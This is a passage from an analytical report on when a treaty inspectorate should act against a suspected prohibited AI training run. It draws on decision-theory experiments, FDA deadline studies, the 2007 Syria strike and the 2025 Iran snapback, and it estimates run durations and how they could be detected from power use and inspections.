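An innocent owner is safer under either minimum threshold than under the budget if fewer than about 7% of the suspected facilities have real runs, but the budget protects the owner much better if half of them do. The budget alone is little guide to how far a finding can be trusted. If only 1% of suspected facilities have a real run, nearly three out of four findings would be wrong.

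A deadline also affects the two promises differently. If 20% of suspected facilities have real runs, lowering the minimum threshold from 0.90 to 0.75 raises an innocent facility's maximum risk of a wrong finding from 2.8% to 8.3%. Under an error budget, the total risk stays at 2.5%, although O'Brien and Fleming's method puts most of it near the end. This protection causes the authority to miss more real runs, because the budget doesn't depend on how harmful a miss would be.

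### Does the date change the evidence?

An accused developer could rightly object that an approaching deadline does not make innocence less likely. If outsiders would be able to see a finished run, each week in which none appears makes innocence slightly more likely.

The threshold is a rule for acting, not a measure of belief. A deadline can change what an authority should do at p = 0.80 without changing p.

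Zhou and Ji give an example from medicine. Two investigators start with the same beliefs about a drug and get the same results from 200 patients, with a z-score of 1.75. Both trials can continue to 400 patients, but the first investigator can look again after 300, while the second must wait until the end. If a false positive is 19 times as bad as a miss and each additional patient has a cost, the first should continue and the second should stop and declare that the drug works. Waiting is worth more to the first investigator, who can look again sooner.

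This reply requires the authority to disclose p. If it announces only that it has "found a violation", readers will give a finding at 0.75 the same weight as one at 0.90, and the announcement will mislead them about the evidence even if the decision to act was right.

### Stopping a run and blaming its developer

The reply is less convincing when the action also declares someone guilty. Buchak argues in *Belief, Credence, and Norms* that acting and blaming follow different rules. A rational person decides what to do by weighing the stakes by her credences, or degrees of belief. To blame someone, she must believe outright that he did it, and a high credence does not always justify that belief.

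Her main example is a legal puzzle about a blue bus that hits a car at night. One company runs 80% of the blue buses in the city, but most courts would not hold it liable on that fact alone. In a similar case, they might accept a witness who is right 75% of the time, even though that probability is lower. In another example, someone steals a phone from a room with only one man and one woman in it. If men were ten times as likely as women to steal phones, betting that the man took it would make sense. He could still fairly object to an accusation, because the evidence is about men in general.

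If Buchak is right, even p = 0.95 may not justify blame. Suppose p is that high only because most buildings with the facility's kind of power supply are used for training. The file would then contain no evidence of what this developer did. An engineer's account of the run might be a better basis for blame, even if it raised p to only 0.75. Raising the threshold for late findings would therefore not be enough, because the type of evidence matters too.

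Enoch and Spectre's *Statistical Resentment* makes a similar distinction. A doctor would be negligent not to use statistics to diagnose a patient, but it would be ridiculous to resent a colleague for speaking ill of you when your only evidence is that almost everyone in the office does. A precautionary shutdown is more like the diagnosis.

They are also suspicious of resenting people for things they have not yet done, even when the evidence is about the particular person. This matters for a ban with a size limit, because a run that the inspectorate stops at 10^23 operations has not exceeded a limit of 10^24, although the draft agreement would already have required approval for it. The inspectorate could have good reason to stop the run but could not yet blame the developer for exceeding the limit.

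These arguments depend on intuitions about examples, and Enoch and Spectre doubt that a single explanation covers them all. The theory of deadlines supports the same distinction without relying on intuition. Reports that arrive after a run has finished cannot help stop it, but they can still help establish who broke the rules. The end of the run is therefore not a deadline for punishment, unless the developer could then destroy the evidence, and it gives no reason to punish on weaker evidence. The inspectorate could order a shutdown at p = 0.75 and keep investigating before it decides whether anyone is guilty.

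In practice, the two decisions are hard to separate. Customers and investors may treat a shutdown as a verdict, whatever the inspectorate calls it. A, the loss from acting wrongly, should include the harm this does to an innocent developer. If that harm raises A from 3B to 9B, the one-shot threshold rises from 0.75 to 0.90, and the inspectorate should not act below that threshold even on the last day.

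## Do people and institutions lower their thresholds when time runs short?

The results so far describe the best plan, which people and institutions may not follow. Psychologists can estimate a person's threshold from hundreds of quick decisions. Drug regulators make fewer decisions, but enough for statistical analysis. Governments so rarely have to decide before a chance to act disappears that we can only look at single cases.

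In the standard laboratory task, a volunteer watches a cloud of moving dots. Some drift left or right together while the rest move at random, and she must say which way the group is drifting. The longer she watches, the more evidence she has. Researchers see only her answer and her response time, so they must infer her threshold. If it falls as she watches, her slow answers should be less accurate than her fast ones. But slow answers can be less accurate even if the threshold stays constant, because trials with weaker evidence take longer and end in more mistakes. Much of the disagreement in this field is about how to tell these explanations apart.

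### Experiments with a deadline

Karşılar, Simen and colleagues (2014) directly tested Frazier and Yu's predictions in *Speed accuracy trade-off under response deadlines*. Ten volunteers judged moving dots, sometimes without a time limit and sometimes with a limit of 0.8 or 1 second. A correct answer earned about one cent, and a wrong or late answer earned nothing.

The time limit made the volunteers faster and less careful. Among answers that took less than 0.8 seconds, 96% were correct in the sessions without a limit and 90% in the blocks with one. But accuracy declined only slightly as the deadline approached, and it never fell to the 50% expected from guessing. A constant threshold could explain the decline if conditions varied a little between trials. The researchers also measured how precisely each volunteer could reproduce a time interval, but they did not find Frazier and Yu's predicted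 link between a poor sense of time and an earlier loss of accuracy.

This is only moderate evidence against falling thresholds. With ten people, a weak relationship would be easy to miss. When the researchers simulated the best falling thresholds, accuracy near the deadline also stayed above 50%.

Murphy, Boonstra and Nieuwenhuis (2016), in *Global gain modulation generates time-dependent urgency during perceptual choice in humans*, got a different result with 21 volunteers and a 1.4-second limit. The penalty for a late answer was ten times the penalty for a wrong one. With the limit, the typical response time dropped from 1.19 to 0.70 seconds, and accuracy fell from 87% to 78%. Volunteers almost never missed the deadline, although 39% of their answers took longer than 1.4 seconds when there was no limit. Their estimated accuracy at the deadline was 50.4%, so by then they were guessing. Models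 with a constant threshold fit the data much worse, because they could not produce such a steep loss of accuracy without also predicting many late answers.

The volunteers lowered their threshold gradually, in almost a straight line, but by the researchers' calculation the best plan was to keep it level at first and drop it steeply near the deadline. Even the volunteers' most accurate answers were less accurate than without a deadline, which indicates that they also set the threshold lower from the start. If the threshold could only fall in a straight line, the best line would be much closer to what they did. Murphy and colleagues suggest that the brain may be unable to produce a sudden drop.

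The two experiments differed in the length of the time limit and the penalty for lateness. Karşılar and colleagues suspect that people can't adjust their thresholds during a decision that lasts less than a second. The penalty may also have mattered. Its size would hardly affect the best plan in Frazier and Yu's calculations, but people may take a deadline more seriously when the penalty for missing it is large. In another experiment, by Thura and colleagues, people also answered with less confidence as a deadline approached, according to *Misspecified models create the appearance of adaptive control during value-based choice* (2026).

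A deadline can affect people even if nobody tells them about it. Kira, Zylberberg and Shadlen (2025), in *Incorporation of a Cost of Deliberation Time in Perceptual Decision Making*, had four volunteers judge moving dots in 40 sessions of about 230 trials each. After ten sessions, the researchers secretly gave some trials a random deadline. They set the deadlines so that about 10% of trials would be cancelled if the volunteers kept deciding as before. A cancelled trial looked like one that ended because the volunteer's eyes moved too early.

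The volunteers became faster and less accurate. Their thresholds had already been falling within each trial, which makes sense when some trials are much harder than others, and they fell more steeply once the deadlines began. Kira and colleagues estimated the shape of each threshold from the response times, without assuming a formula. The shapes differed among the four volunteers, but all of them came close to the best possible performance. They had thousands of trials to learn from and saw their points per minute after each one, advantages an inspectorate would not have.

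### A threshold that researchers can see

In *Learning to Allocate Limited Time to Decisions with Different Expected Outcomes*, Khodadadi, Fakhari and Busemeyer (2018) used a task that didn't require them to infer the threshold. Volunteers watched a canoe move one step left or right every half second and had to say which of two flags it would eventually reach. On easy trials, each step had a 65% chance of being toward the correct flag.

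This task closely resembles the inspectorate's problem. Each step the canoe takes is like a report that is right 65% of the time, and its distance from the centre is like the number of reports by which one side leads the other. The canoe's position when the volunteer answers therefore shows how much evidence she required.

In the first experiment, a signal told 26 volunteers whether the next trial would be easy or hard. Easy trials were worth 20 coins and hard ones 1, and on hard trials each step was right 51% of the time. Each trial had a 15-second limit. The volunteers had 40 one-minute rounds to win as many coins as possible, so time spent on one trial left less for the others.

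On easy trials, the best plan was to wait for a lead of between three and four steps, keep that threshold for about 13 seconds, and then lower it quickly. By the last five rounds, 11 of the 26 volunteers had a threshold statistically indistinguishable from the best level, eight had a lower one, and seven had a higher one. On hard trials, the best plan was to guess at once, because the evidence was almost uninformative and the prize almost worthless, but 12 of the 26 never learned to do this.

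Models in which the threshold changed during a trial fitted the data better than models in which it stayed level. Compared with the best level-threshold model, the distance at which people answered shrank by about 4 pixels for every extra second, on a scale where one step was 45 pixels. So the volunteers lowered their thresholds gradually, whereas the best plan was to keep the threshold level for a long time and then drop it late. Murphy and colleagues found much the same with dots.

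In the second experiment, 20 volunteers had no signal of how hard a trial would be. The best plan was now a single threshold that fell throughout the trial, because a canoe still near the centre after several seconds was probably on a hard trial. Only two or three volunteers' behaviour fitted this plan, depending on the statistical criterion. The others seemed to judge the difficulty first and then use one of two constant thresholds. People answered hard trials later and with the canoe closer to the centre, so an observer who looked only at average behaviour could easily mistake the two constant thresholds for a single falling one.

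The mistake made little difference to earnings. At its best, judging difficulty first would earn 0.88 coins per unit of time, compared with 0.905 for the single falling threshold. A simple rule with two levels can therefore perform almost as well as the best curve.

Khodadadi and colleagues also noticed that people changed their thresholds more after a mistake than after a success. People who had just made a mistake tended to demand more evidence on the next trial of the same kind, even though one mistake is weak evidence that the threshold was too low.

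### Experiments without a deadline

Many experiments have no deadline, but their difficulty varies unpredictably. Thresholds should fall in these experiments because, as Fudenberg and colleagues argue, long indecision suggests that the evidence is weak.

Drugowitsch, Moreno-Bote and colleagues (2012), in *The Cost of Accumulating Evidence in Perceptual Decision Making*, studied two monkeys and six people who could answer whenever they liked. They assumed that the subjects followed the best plan, then calculated what penalty for waiting would explain their choices. The penalty was roughly constant for a short time and then rose. With no penalty or a constant one, the best plan did not match the subjects' behaviour, so varying difficulty alone could not explain how fast the thresholds fell.

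This method assumes that people choose the best threshold, so it cannot show that they do. Fudenberg and his colleagues proved that almost any pattern of thresholds is best for some schedule of costs. Participants in the experiment also received the same payment however well they performed, so the researchers had to guess the participants' goals.

Bhui (2019), in *Testing Optimal Timing in Value-Linked Decision Making*, fixed the stakes in advance. Some dots moved left and others right, and a volunteer's pay was proportional to the number that moved in the direction she chose. A long wait therefore suggested that the trial was difficult and that a mistake would cost little. Falling thresholds gave the best fit for 21 of the 23 volunteers. For 16 of them, Fudenberg and colleagues' approximation of the optimal threshold fit best. Accuracy fell by about one percentage point for each extra second,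 and some answers took as long as 28 seconds.

These shares are high, but the test favoured falling thresholds. Bhui compared only simple models, because complicated ones are hard to tell apart, so his level-threshold model left out some of the variation between trials that can also make slow answers less accurate.

The largest comparison, *Revisiting the evidence of collapsing boundaries and urgency signals in perceptual decision-making* (Hawkins, Forstmann and colleagues, 2015), reanalysed data from people and monkeys in three kinds of task. Overall, level thresholds explained the data better than falling ones, although the answer may depend on details such as how much practice the subjects had. Bhui notes that the best model varied widely among the studies in this comparison, and that falling thresholds improved the fit in a number of them.

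The results may be mixed partly because people are sensitive to the task. In experiments that accompanied Malhotra and colleagues' theoretical work, volunteers changed their thresholds surprisingly well, though imperfectly, when this would earn them more, according to the Psychonomic Society's *Shrinking boundaries during sequences of sequential sampling*.

People can also wait too long when no one sets them a time limit. Bhui describes an experiment in which Oud and colleagues gave each volunteer a personal limit. The limits contained no new information, but they raised earnings by an average of 15 cents on a payment of about $18, so the volunteers had not been losing much by waiting.

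### Drug approvals before a review deadline

Since 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has collected fees from drug companies and committed to target dates for its reviews. The usual targets are ten months for a standard application and six for a priority one (Honryo, 2026, *Dynamic Screening with Stochastic Evidence*). The FDA can meet a target by approving the drug or declining to approve it, and a drug is not automatically approved if the agency misses the date.

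In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found that FDA approvals became concentrated in the weeks just before review deadlines. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons, compared with drugs approved at other times. They also had 4.4 times the odds of later receiving a black-box warning, the most serious kind on a US drug label. The withdrawal estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.3 to 27.8, because few drugs leave the market for safety reasons.

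FDA staff wrote to the journal that the dataset contained errors and that the agency's own records did not support the conclusion. Carpenter and his co-authors published a correction and a new analysis in July 2008 but stood by their main finding. With so few withdrawals, reclassifying a handful of drugs could change the odds considerably, so the original figures are a poor guide to the size of the effect.

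Later studies support a smaller effect. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), Carpenter and different co-authors again found more safety problems among drugs that the FDA approved just before its deadlines. Downing and colleagues (2017) counted withdrawals, new black-box warnings and official safety announcements for 222 new drugs and biological treatments that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. Treatments approved close to the deadline had 1.9 times the rate of such events (95% interval 1.2 to 3.1).

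Informal deadlines may have a similar effect. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) found that drug approvals in several countries surge in December, at the end of each month and before major national holidays. Drugs approved during these surges had more reports of serious harm, including deaths. The paper suggests that officials hurry to finish pending work.

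A lower threshold would produce this pattern, but there are other possible explanations. Officials might require the same probability that a drug is safe but estimate it less carefully when rushed. The 2012 study found signs of this in data from the FDA's advisory committees, which suggested that deadlines cut short the last stage of discussion. Drugs whose reviews last until the deadline may also differ from the rest in ways the researchers could not measure. A later warning does not prove that an approval was wrong, because a drug can have a serious side effect and still do more good than harm.

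The theory predicts that both thresholds move as a deadline approaches, so late refusals should be less reliable too. These studies could not test this, because a drug that never reaches patients has no safety record. A complete test would have to count good drugs that the FDA turned down in the last weeks before the deadline.

Even if officials did lower their threshold, patients would not necessarily benefit. A review deadline differs from the end of a training run because the FDA can still use what it learns from another month of review, although patients wait longer for a drug that works. The deadline makes a late decision worse for the agency, but it does not make the drug more urgent. An inspectorate whose superiors demand a verdict by the end of the quarter would have the same incentive to decide too soon.

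A deadline can also change how the party under review behaves. In Honryo's model, a company may know that its drug is useless, and favourable evidence arrives at random times, but only if the drug works. Companies with useless drugs gradually withdraw during a long review. A shorter review ends before some of them would have left, which makes the regulator worse off. A deadline can instead help the regulator if it commits to refusing any drug that has no favourable evidence by a fixed date, because a company that knows its drug is useless then has no reason to apply. This works better than a review without such a commitment when evidence for good drugs arrives quickly enough. The model shows that regulators can gain from a deadline while keeping their standard of proof high, but it contains no data on what they actually do.

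### Syria's reactor, 2007

When a government makes a single decision, we cannot observe what it would have done with the same evidence earlier. We can still ask how strong the evidence was, which date mattered, and whether something other than the deadline explains the choice.

In the spring of 2007, Israel showed the US government photographs from inside a building at al-Kibar, in eastern Syria. They appeared to show a nuclear reactor like the one North Korea had used to make plutonium for weapons. In a briefing for reporters in April 2008, senior US intelligence officials said they had high confidence that the building was a reactor and that North Korea had helped with it. They also believed it was part of a weapons programme, because the reactor seemed unsuitable for anything else, but they had only low confidence in this because they had not found a plant for extracting plutonium or any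 work on a warhead.

The deadline was the reactor's start-up, because bombing it once it was running could have spread radioactive material, possibly into the nearby Euphrates. The US officials judged that by August 2007 it was close to operating.

In his memoir *Decision Points* (2010), George W. Bush writes that Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked him to bomb the reactor in Syria. Bush replied that he could not justify attacking a sovereign country unless his intelligence agencies said it had a weapons programme. He proposed to expose the reactor publicly and demand that Syria dismantle it, with military action as a later option. Olmert rejected this plan, and Israeli aircraft destroyed the building on 6 September 2007.

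Israel and the United States had much the same evidence and faced the same start-up date, so neither factor easily explains why they disagreed. One difference was that Israel treated a secret reactor in Syria as sufficient reason to act, while Bush wanted proof of a weapons programme. The evidence made the reactor highly probable but a weapons programme much less so. An inspectorate could face the same problem if it were sure that a building contained thousands of AI chips but unsure whether they were training a prohibited model.

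The stakes also differed. A Syrian bomb would have threatened Israel far more directly than the United States, which raised Israel's B. The United States had invaded Iraq in 2003 on mistaken weapons intelligence, and another such error would have been very damaging, which raised its A. The one-shot threshold was therefore higher for the United States, and the two governments could reasonably have reached different decisions even if they had agreed on every probability.

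The case does not show that Israel lowered its threshold as the start-up date approached. Israel already had strong evidence in the spring, and it spent part of the following months trying to persuade the United States to act. The deadline may explain why it did not wait beyond September, but Israeli leaders also feared that a leak would warn Syria. In 2011, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, concluded that the building was very likely a reactor. This supports the judgement both governments shared but does not settle their disagreement.

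### UN sanctions on Iran, 2025

In the second case, the deadline was 18 October 2025, when the right to restore UN sanctions on Iran was due to expire. Security Council Resolution 2231 had lifted those sanctions under the 2015 nuclear agreement, but it let parties to the agreement bring them back if Iran seriously broke its commitments. The Council could stop this "snapback" only by passing a new resolution within 30 days, which any permanent member could veto.

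France, Germany and the United Kingdom started the process on 28 August. The response time was 30 days, so the three countries had to start by about 18 September for the sanctions to return before the right to reimpose them expired. Russia, which opposed the move, was also due to take over the Council's presidency in October. The Council failed to pass a resolution that would have kept the sanctions lifted, and they returned on the night of 27–28 September. Iran, Russia and China rejected the process as unlawful.

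By then there was little doubt that Iran had exceeded the agreement's limits. The agreement allowed uranium enrichment only up to 3.67%, but the IAEA reported in May 2025 that Iran had more than 400 kilograms enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade. Iran had openly exceeded some of the limits since 2019, arguing that it was entitled to because the United States had left the agreement in 2018 and restored its own sanctions. The dispute was therefore mostly about whether Iran's conduct justified sanctions, and more reports about its uranium could not settle that.

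The three governments could have acted on the same central fact years earlier. They had waited partly because the threat of sanctions gave them influence in negotiations. In the summer of 2025, they offered to extend the deadline if Iran resumed talks with the United States, readmitted inspectors and accounted for its enriched uranium. When they judged that Iran had not met these conditions, they used their right to trigger sanctions before that right expired.

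The governments acted like the holder of a call option who waits until just before it expires to exercise it. The deadline made waiting less valuable, consistent with the theory, but most of what they stood to lose was bargaining power. They had also begun to lose information, because Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June, and inspectors could no longer verify where the enriched uranium was. Receiving fewer useful reports would have given the governments a reason to stop waiting even without an expiry date.

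The expiry date is a good explanation for why the three governments acted in August 2025. Their timing does not show that they accepted weaker evidence of a violation, since they had enough evidence long before.

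## How well can outsiders estimate when a suspected run will finish?

The inspectorate would have to use what it knows about the developer's chips and plans to estimate when a secret training run will end, because outsiders have no document that gives the date. By contrast, a published resolution fixed the date on which the right to restore sanctions on Iran would expire. The inspectorate could hope to be right to within about two months if it has good information, but it could be wrong by half a year if its information is poor.

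During a training run, the chips work through the data in batches and adjust the model slightly after each one. The size of the model and the amount of data determine how many arithmetic operations this takes in total. The duration then follows from a simple formula:

duration = total operations / (number of chips × speed of each chip × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of the chips' maximum speed that the run achieves. It stays well below 100%, partly because the chips spend time waiting for data and for each other.

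An H100, an AI chip from Nvidia, can perform 989 trillion operations a second. At 40% utilisation, 20,000 H100s together perform about 7.9 × 10^18 operations a second. A run of 10^26 operations on these chips would therefore take 12.6 million seconds, or 146 days.

### How errors in the inputs add up

Suppose the inspectorate has no chip count but knows that the facility draws 32 megawatts. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, estimates that an H100 and its share of the server use about 1 kilowatt and that cooling adds 60%, which implies 20,000 chips. But cooling can add 30% to 110%, so the same 32 megawatts could supply between 15,000 and 25,000 chips. If the developer has newer chips that do more work per watt, even the upper figure could understate the facility's computing power.

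Utilisation is harder to observe. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15% to 35% for the main stage of training on the H800, which is similar to the H100 but has slower memory and connections. The assumed range for the H100s here is 30% to 50%.

With 25,000 chips at 50% utilisation, the run would take 94 days. With 15,000 chips at 30%, it would take 260. Both estimates would have to be wrong in the same direction to produce these extremes, which is unlikely if the errors are independent. If each range has an 80% chance of containing the true value, the duration has about an 80% chance of being between 109 and 224 days, with a median of 156. (This treats the errors as bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, which suits a formula that only multiplies and divides.)

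The run could take half as long as estimated if either of two other assumptions is wrong. An H100 works twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with the 16-bit numbers assumed above, and outsiders may not know which the developer uses. The facility may also be one of several. If a second site with another 20,000 chips is working on the same model, the run could finish in about 73 days, and the inspectorate could not learn this from anything it sees at the first site.

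### How long do runs usually last?

Earlier runs provide a rough check on the arithmetic, but runs have been getting longer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, studied 38 large language models that were each among the five largest by training compute (total operations) when released. It estimated that training time has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.3 to 1.5. At that rate, training time roughly doubles in two years, so an inspectorate that relied on two-year-old examples would expect a run to finish in about half the time it now takes.

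Epoch AI also estimates that runs longer than about nine months do not make economic sense. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) explains why. A developer who wants the best possible model by a certain date must choose when to start. If they start later, they can get better chips and training methods for the same money, but they have less time to use them.

If the run would last L years, delaying the start by a day gives up a share of the run equal to one day divided by L. If chips and methods together improve at a rate of g a year, the same delay makes the rest of the run more productive by a share equal to g times one day. The loss and the gain are equal when

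L = 1/g

Here g is the sum of the natural logarithms of the yearly growth factors. Epoch AI puts these factors at 1.35 for the computing power a dollar buys and 3 for the efficiency of training methods, so g = ln 1.35 + ln 3 = 1.40. The longest sensible run is therefore 1/g = 0.71 years, or 8.6 months, with a 90% interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. A rival who started later would overtake a developer who trained for longer.

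This helps rule out very late dates, but it gives no earliest date. Sevilla and colleagues point out that a developer who rents chips has a reason to wait and then train briefly on many more of them. Their argument also assumes that developers want as much computing as possible for their money, but a developer trying to keep a run secret may care more about using little power.

### Why a treaty could make runs longer

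If a treaty slows technical progress, a developer gains less by starting later, so longer runs become worthwhile. To calculate the new limit under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, Parshall assumes that hardware would improve by 6% a year and training methods by 50%, while budgets would grow by 3%. This makes g about 0.49 and the longest sensible run 740 days, or about two years. At today's rates, he gets 4.5 months. Epoch AI gets a higher figure than 4.5 months because it leaves out budget growth, on the grounds that developers can add newly bought chips during a run.

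The two-year figure depends mostly on the assumption about training methods. If the treaty held back chips and budgets but methods continued to improve threefold a year, the limit would be about ten months.

A developer with more time needs fewer chips. Completing 10^26 operations in 740 days at 40% utilisation would take about 4,000 H100s instead of 20,000, and those 4,000 would draw a little over 6 megawatts. *How to Catch a GPU* puts the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts. Slower progress would give the inspectorate more time to investigate a suspected run, but it would also help the developer avoid suspicion.

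### When does a run start, and when is it finished?

The formula gives only a duration, so the inspectorate also needs a starting date. A facility may have been busy for months before the run began. Denain and Wu found that final training runs accounted for about 10% of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024. The shares were 12% and 23% at two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax. The rest went to work such as experiments, generating data and training models that were never released. If the inspectorate knows only that a run began in January or February and will last 109 to 224 days, the run could finish at any time from late April to mid-October.

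The end is no easier to define. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, separates pretraining, where a model learns from text, from a later stage of reinforcement learning, where it learns to write code and solve science problems, among other things. The later stage can make a large difference to a model's capabilities. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had almost the same pretraining results but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's index of capabilities, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than o3, also from OpenAI, but scored 137 to o3's 149. Test conditions varied, so small differences in score mean little.

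Reinforcement learning also uses chips much less efficiently than pretraining. If it took a tenth as many operations and ran at 10% utilisation on the same 20,000 chips, it would add 59 days to the original 146. An inspectorate that counted only pretraining would expect the finished model about two months too early.

But a model can be dangerous before its training is complete. Developers save copies during a run so that a breakdown does not destroy the work, and a saved copy may already be useful. In a LessWrong reply on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov infers from the companies' published curves that OpenAI and Anthropic probably both continue to pretrain existing models. If so, one long run can produce several models and has no single finish date. If half of the 10^26 operations are enough for a dangerous model, the copy saved around day 73 may already be dangerous.

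The legal limit does not help either. On 20,000 H100s, a run passes the draft agreement's limit of 10^24 operations after about 35 hours, so an inspectorate with weekly reports could rarely act before the violation was complete, but nearly all the harm would still be to come. For deciding when to act, a run is finished when the developer has a dangerous model that a shutdown could no longer take away, perhaps because a copy is already at another site. If part of the harm is possible earlier, the inspectorate can treat the harm as building up gradually.

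Outsiders may not notice even when a run has finished. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reported that in December 2026 Anthropic published charts that included three unreleased internal models, dated August, September and November. The November model scored well above the best one on sale. Anthropic had kept the August model to itself for about four months despite having customers and investors, and a developer breaking a treaty would have far more reason to do so.

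### How far off have outside estimates been?

The total number of operations is the input that outsiders know least about, because it depends on the developer's plans. AI companies usually keep the figure secret, so outsiders can rarely check their estimates. One chance came with the charts in December, when Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 had used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some of the most capable models of their time. His colleague Sam McCandlish added that outsiders generally overestimate the company's training compute, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

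An earlier correction of this kind came from Anthropic, which contacted a writer after publication to explain that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would not count as a 10^26-operation model (quoted in Willison, 2025).

Nesov's estimate shows how large the error can be. He had guessed that Anthropic first trained its Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10^26 operations on the equivalent of 50,000 H100s. After the disclosure, he considered a total a quarter as large. He now thinks Anthropic may have used the equivalent of 25,000 H100s, and 16-bit numbers instead of 8-bit ones.

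At 40% utilisation, both versions imply a run of 88 days. Nesov had overestimated the cluster's speed by the same factor as the total number of operations, so the two errors cancel. They would not cancel for an inspectorate that had already counted the chips. If it had counted 20,000 H100s and guessed that the run would take 3 × 10^26 operations, it would expect the run to last 439 days. If the run actually took 10^26 operations, it would finish after 146 days, when the inspectorate still expected it to last another 293.

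The disclosure gives only an upper limit and covers one company, which believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals. Guesses about other developers may be more accurate. Still, overestimating the total is the more dangerous error for an inspectorate, because it makes the deadline seem further away than it is.

Better training methods can cause the same error. Epoch AI's *the least understood driver of ai progress* defines software progress as a fall in the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If methods improve threefold a year, a model that needs 10^26 operations today will need 5.8 × 10^25 in six months, and a run started then on the same chips would take 84 days instead of 146. If methods improve by only 50% a year, as Parshall assumes under a treaty, the run would take 119 days. A run already under way benefits less because developers may largely fix the method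 at the start, as Sevilla and colleagues note. An inspectorate should therefore base its estimate on the compute a model requires when the run begins, not on figures for older models.

### Which observations narrow the date?

An observation can change the estimated completion date without changing p. If a company serving customers would be just as likely to have 20,000 chips as one training a secret model, finding 20,000 chips is not evidence of a violation. The count still shows how fast a run would go if there were one. A report about chips alone could therefore change the decision from waiting to acting, because a higher completion risk can make acting the best choice even if p stays the same.

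Sales records often show what chips a company owns but not where they are. *How to Catch a GPU* describes how Epoch AI linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to their owners. But a related catalogue of large facilities located only 15% of the world total. For a particular building, the power supply may be a better guide to the number of chips, though it still leaves a wide range of possible values.

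The pattern of power use is better evidence of whether a run exists. During training, the chips alternate about once a second between calculating and exchanging results, and their power use rises and falls with this cycle. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method for recognising the cycle with a meter on the facility's supply. In simulations where the operator did not try to hide the run, the method detected at least 96% of training runs and raised a false alarm 1% of the time. At those rates, a detection has a likelihood ratio of at least 96, which makes it stronger evidence than five incriminating reports of the kind that is right 70% of the time.

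That figure is too optimistic for a real case. The meter responds to any load with a similar rhythm, and an unrelated machine that triggers it once will probably trigger it again, so repeated detections add little evidence. The meter also cannot distinguish a prohibited run from a permitted one. Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real facility with many chips.

An operator could hide the rhythm by varying the amount of work in each cycle, but this makes training less efficient. In small-scale tests, the most effective disguise required 93% to 267% more compute for the same result. If the same held for a large run, a 146-day run would take about 280 to 540 days, so evidence of hiding is a reason to expect a later finish.

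Power records can also help with the starting date. Parshall studied much smaller sites, with 16 H100s that together draw about 26 kilowatts. At a substation meter with a load of around 1 megawatt, switching on such a site causes a jump seven or eight times the normal night-time fluctuation. If a utility has kept its records, the inspectorate could look for the day a suspected facility's power use jumped. That is the earliest date a run of that size could have begun there, though the facility may have run experiments first.

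Most of Parshall's results concern finding sites that nobody suspects yet. A site with its own meter is easy to spot because it uses a lot of power day and night. Among 796 measured buildings that used at least twice as much power as a 16-chip site, only six had such a constant load. BC Hydro, a utility in British Columbia, did something similar when it compared readings at different points in its network to find cannabis growers who were stealing electricity. Parshall estimates that the growers' sites drew 20 to 40 kilowatts each, and BC Hydro cut the theft by over 80%.

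A site behind the meter of a large factory does not stand out in this way, so inspectors would have to visit to find it. To complete 10^26 operations within two years, a developer using 16-chip sites would need about 130 of them. Parshall counts roughly 235,000 places in the United States that could conceal one, and calculates that fewer than 3,000 random inspections a year would have a 95% chance of finding at least one site within two years. This assumes that an inspector who visits the right building always finds the chips. A run of 10^25 operations needs only 13 sites, which raises the number of inspections required to about 24,000 a year. Finding one site would be strong evidence that a run exists, but the finish date would depend on how many other sites there were.

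Informants can provide both kinds of evidence. An engineer may know the planned total, the starting date and whether the developer is already testing saved copies. The most useful fact might be how much of the run is complete. If 60% of the work took 90 days, the remaining 40% should take another 60 days at the same speed. This calculation does not require the chip count, the utilisation or the planned total.

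An informant who invented the run would also have invented its schedule. The inspectorate should therefore estimate separately how much his account raises p and when the run would finish if it were real. Only the second estimate belongs in the completion risk, and it should allow for the chance that he is right about the run but wrong about its timing.

### From a range of dates to a weekly risk

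To calculate the weekly completion risk, the inspectorate assumes that the run is real and divides a total probability of 100% among the weeks in which it might finish. The risk for a given week is the probability that the run finishes that week divided by the probability that it finishes that week or later. With the earlier range of 109 to 224 days, for example, the run has a 6.5% chance of finishing in its 20th week and a 71% chance of still being under way when that week begins, so the risk for that week is 6.5/71, or about 9%.

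The next table shows the results for a known starting date. The middle columns use that range, which is based on a known total of 10^26 operations. The last two columns assume that the total is also uncertain, with an 80% chance that it is between half and twice that number. This widens the range to between 71 and 341 days but leaves the median at 156.

| Week of the run | Risk, total known | Still unfinished | Risk, total uncertain | Still unfinished |
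|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1% | 99% | 4% | 88% |
| 16 | 4% | 92% | 5% | 74% |
| 20 | 9% | 71% | 5% | 60% |
| 24 | 13% | 46% | 6% | 48% |
| 28 | 16% | 25% | 6% | 38% |
| 32 | 18% | 12% | 6% | 29% |

The risk climbs steadily when the total is known, but starts higher and levels off at about 6% when the total is uncertain. Once the risk is almost constant, the inspectorate has little reason to lower its threshold from week to week. The "still unfinished" columns give S at the start of each week, which an inspectorate needs if it could not see the run finish.

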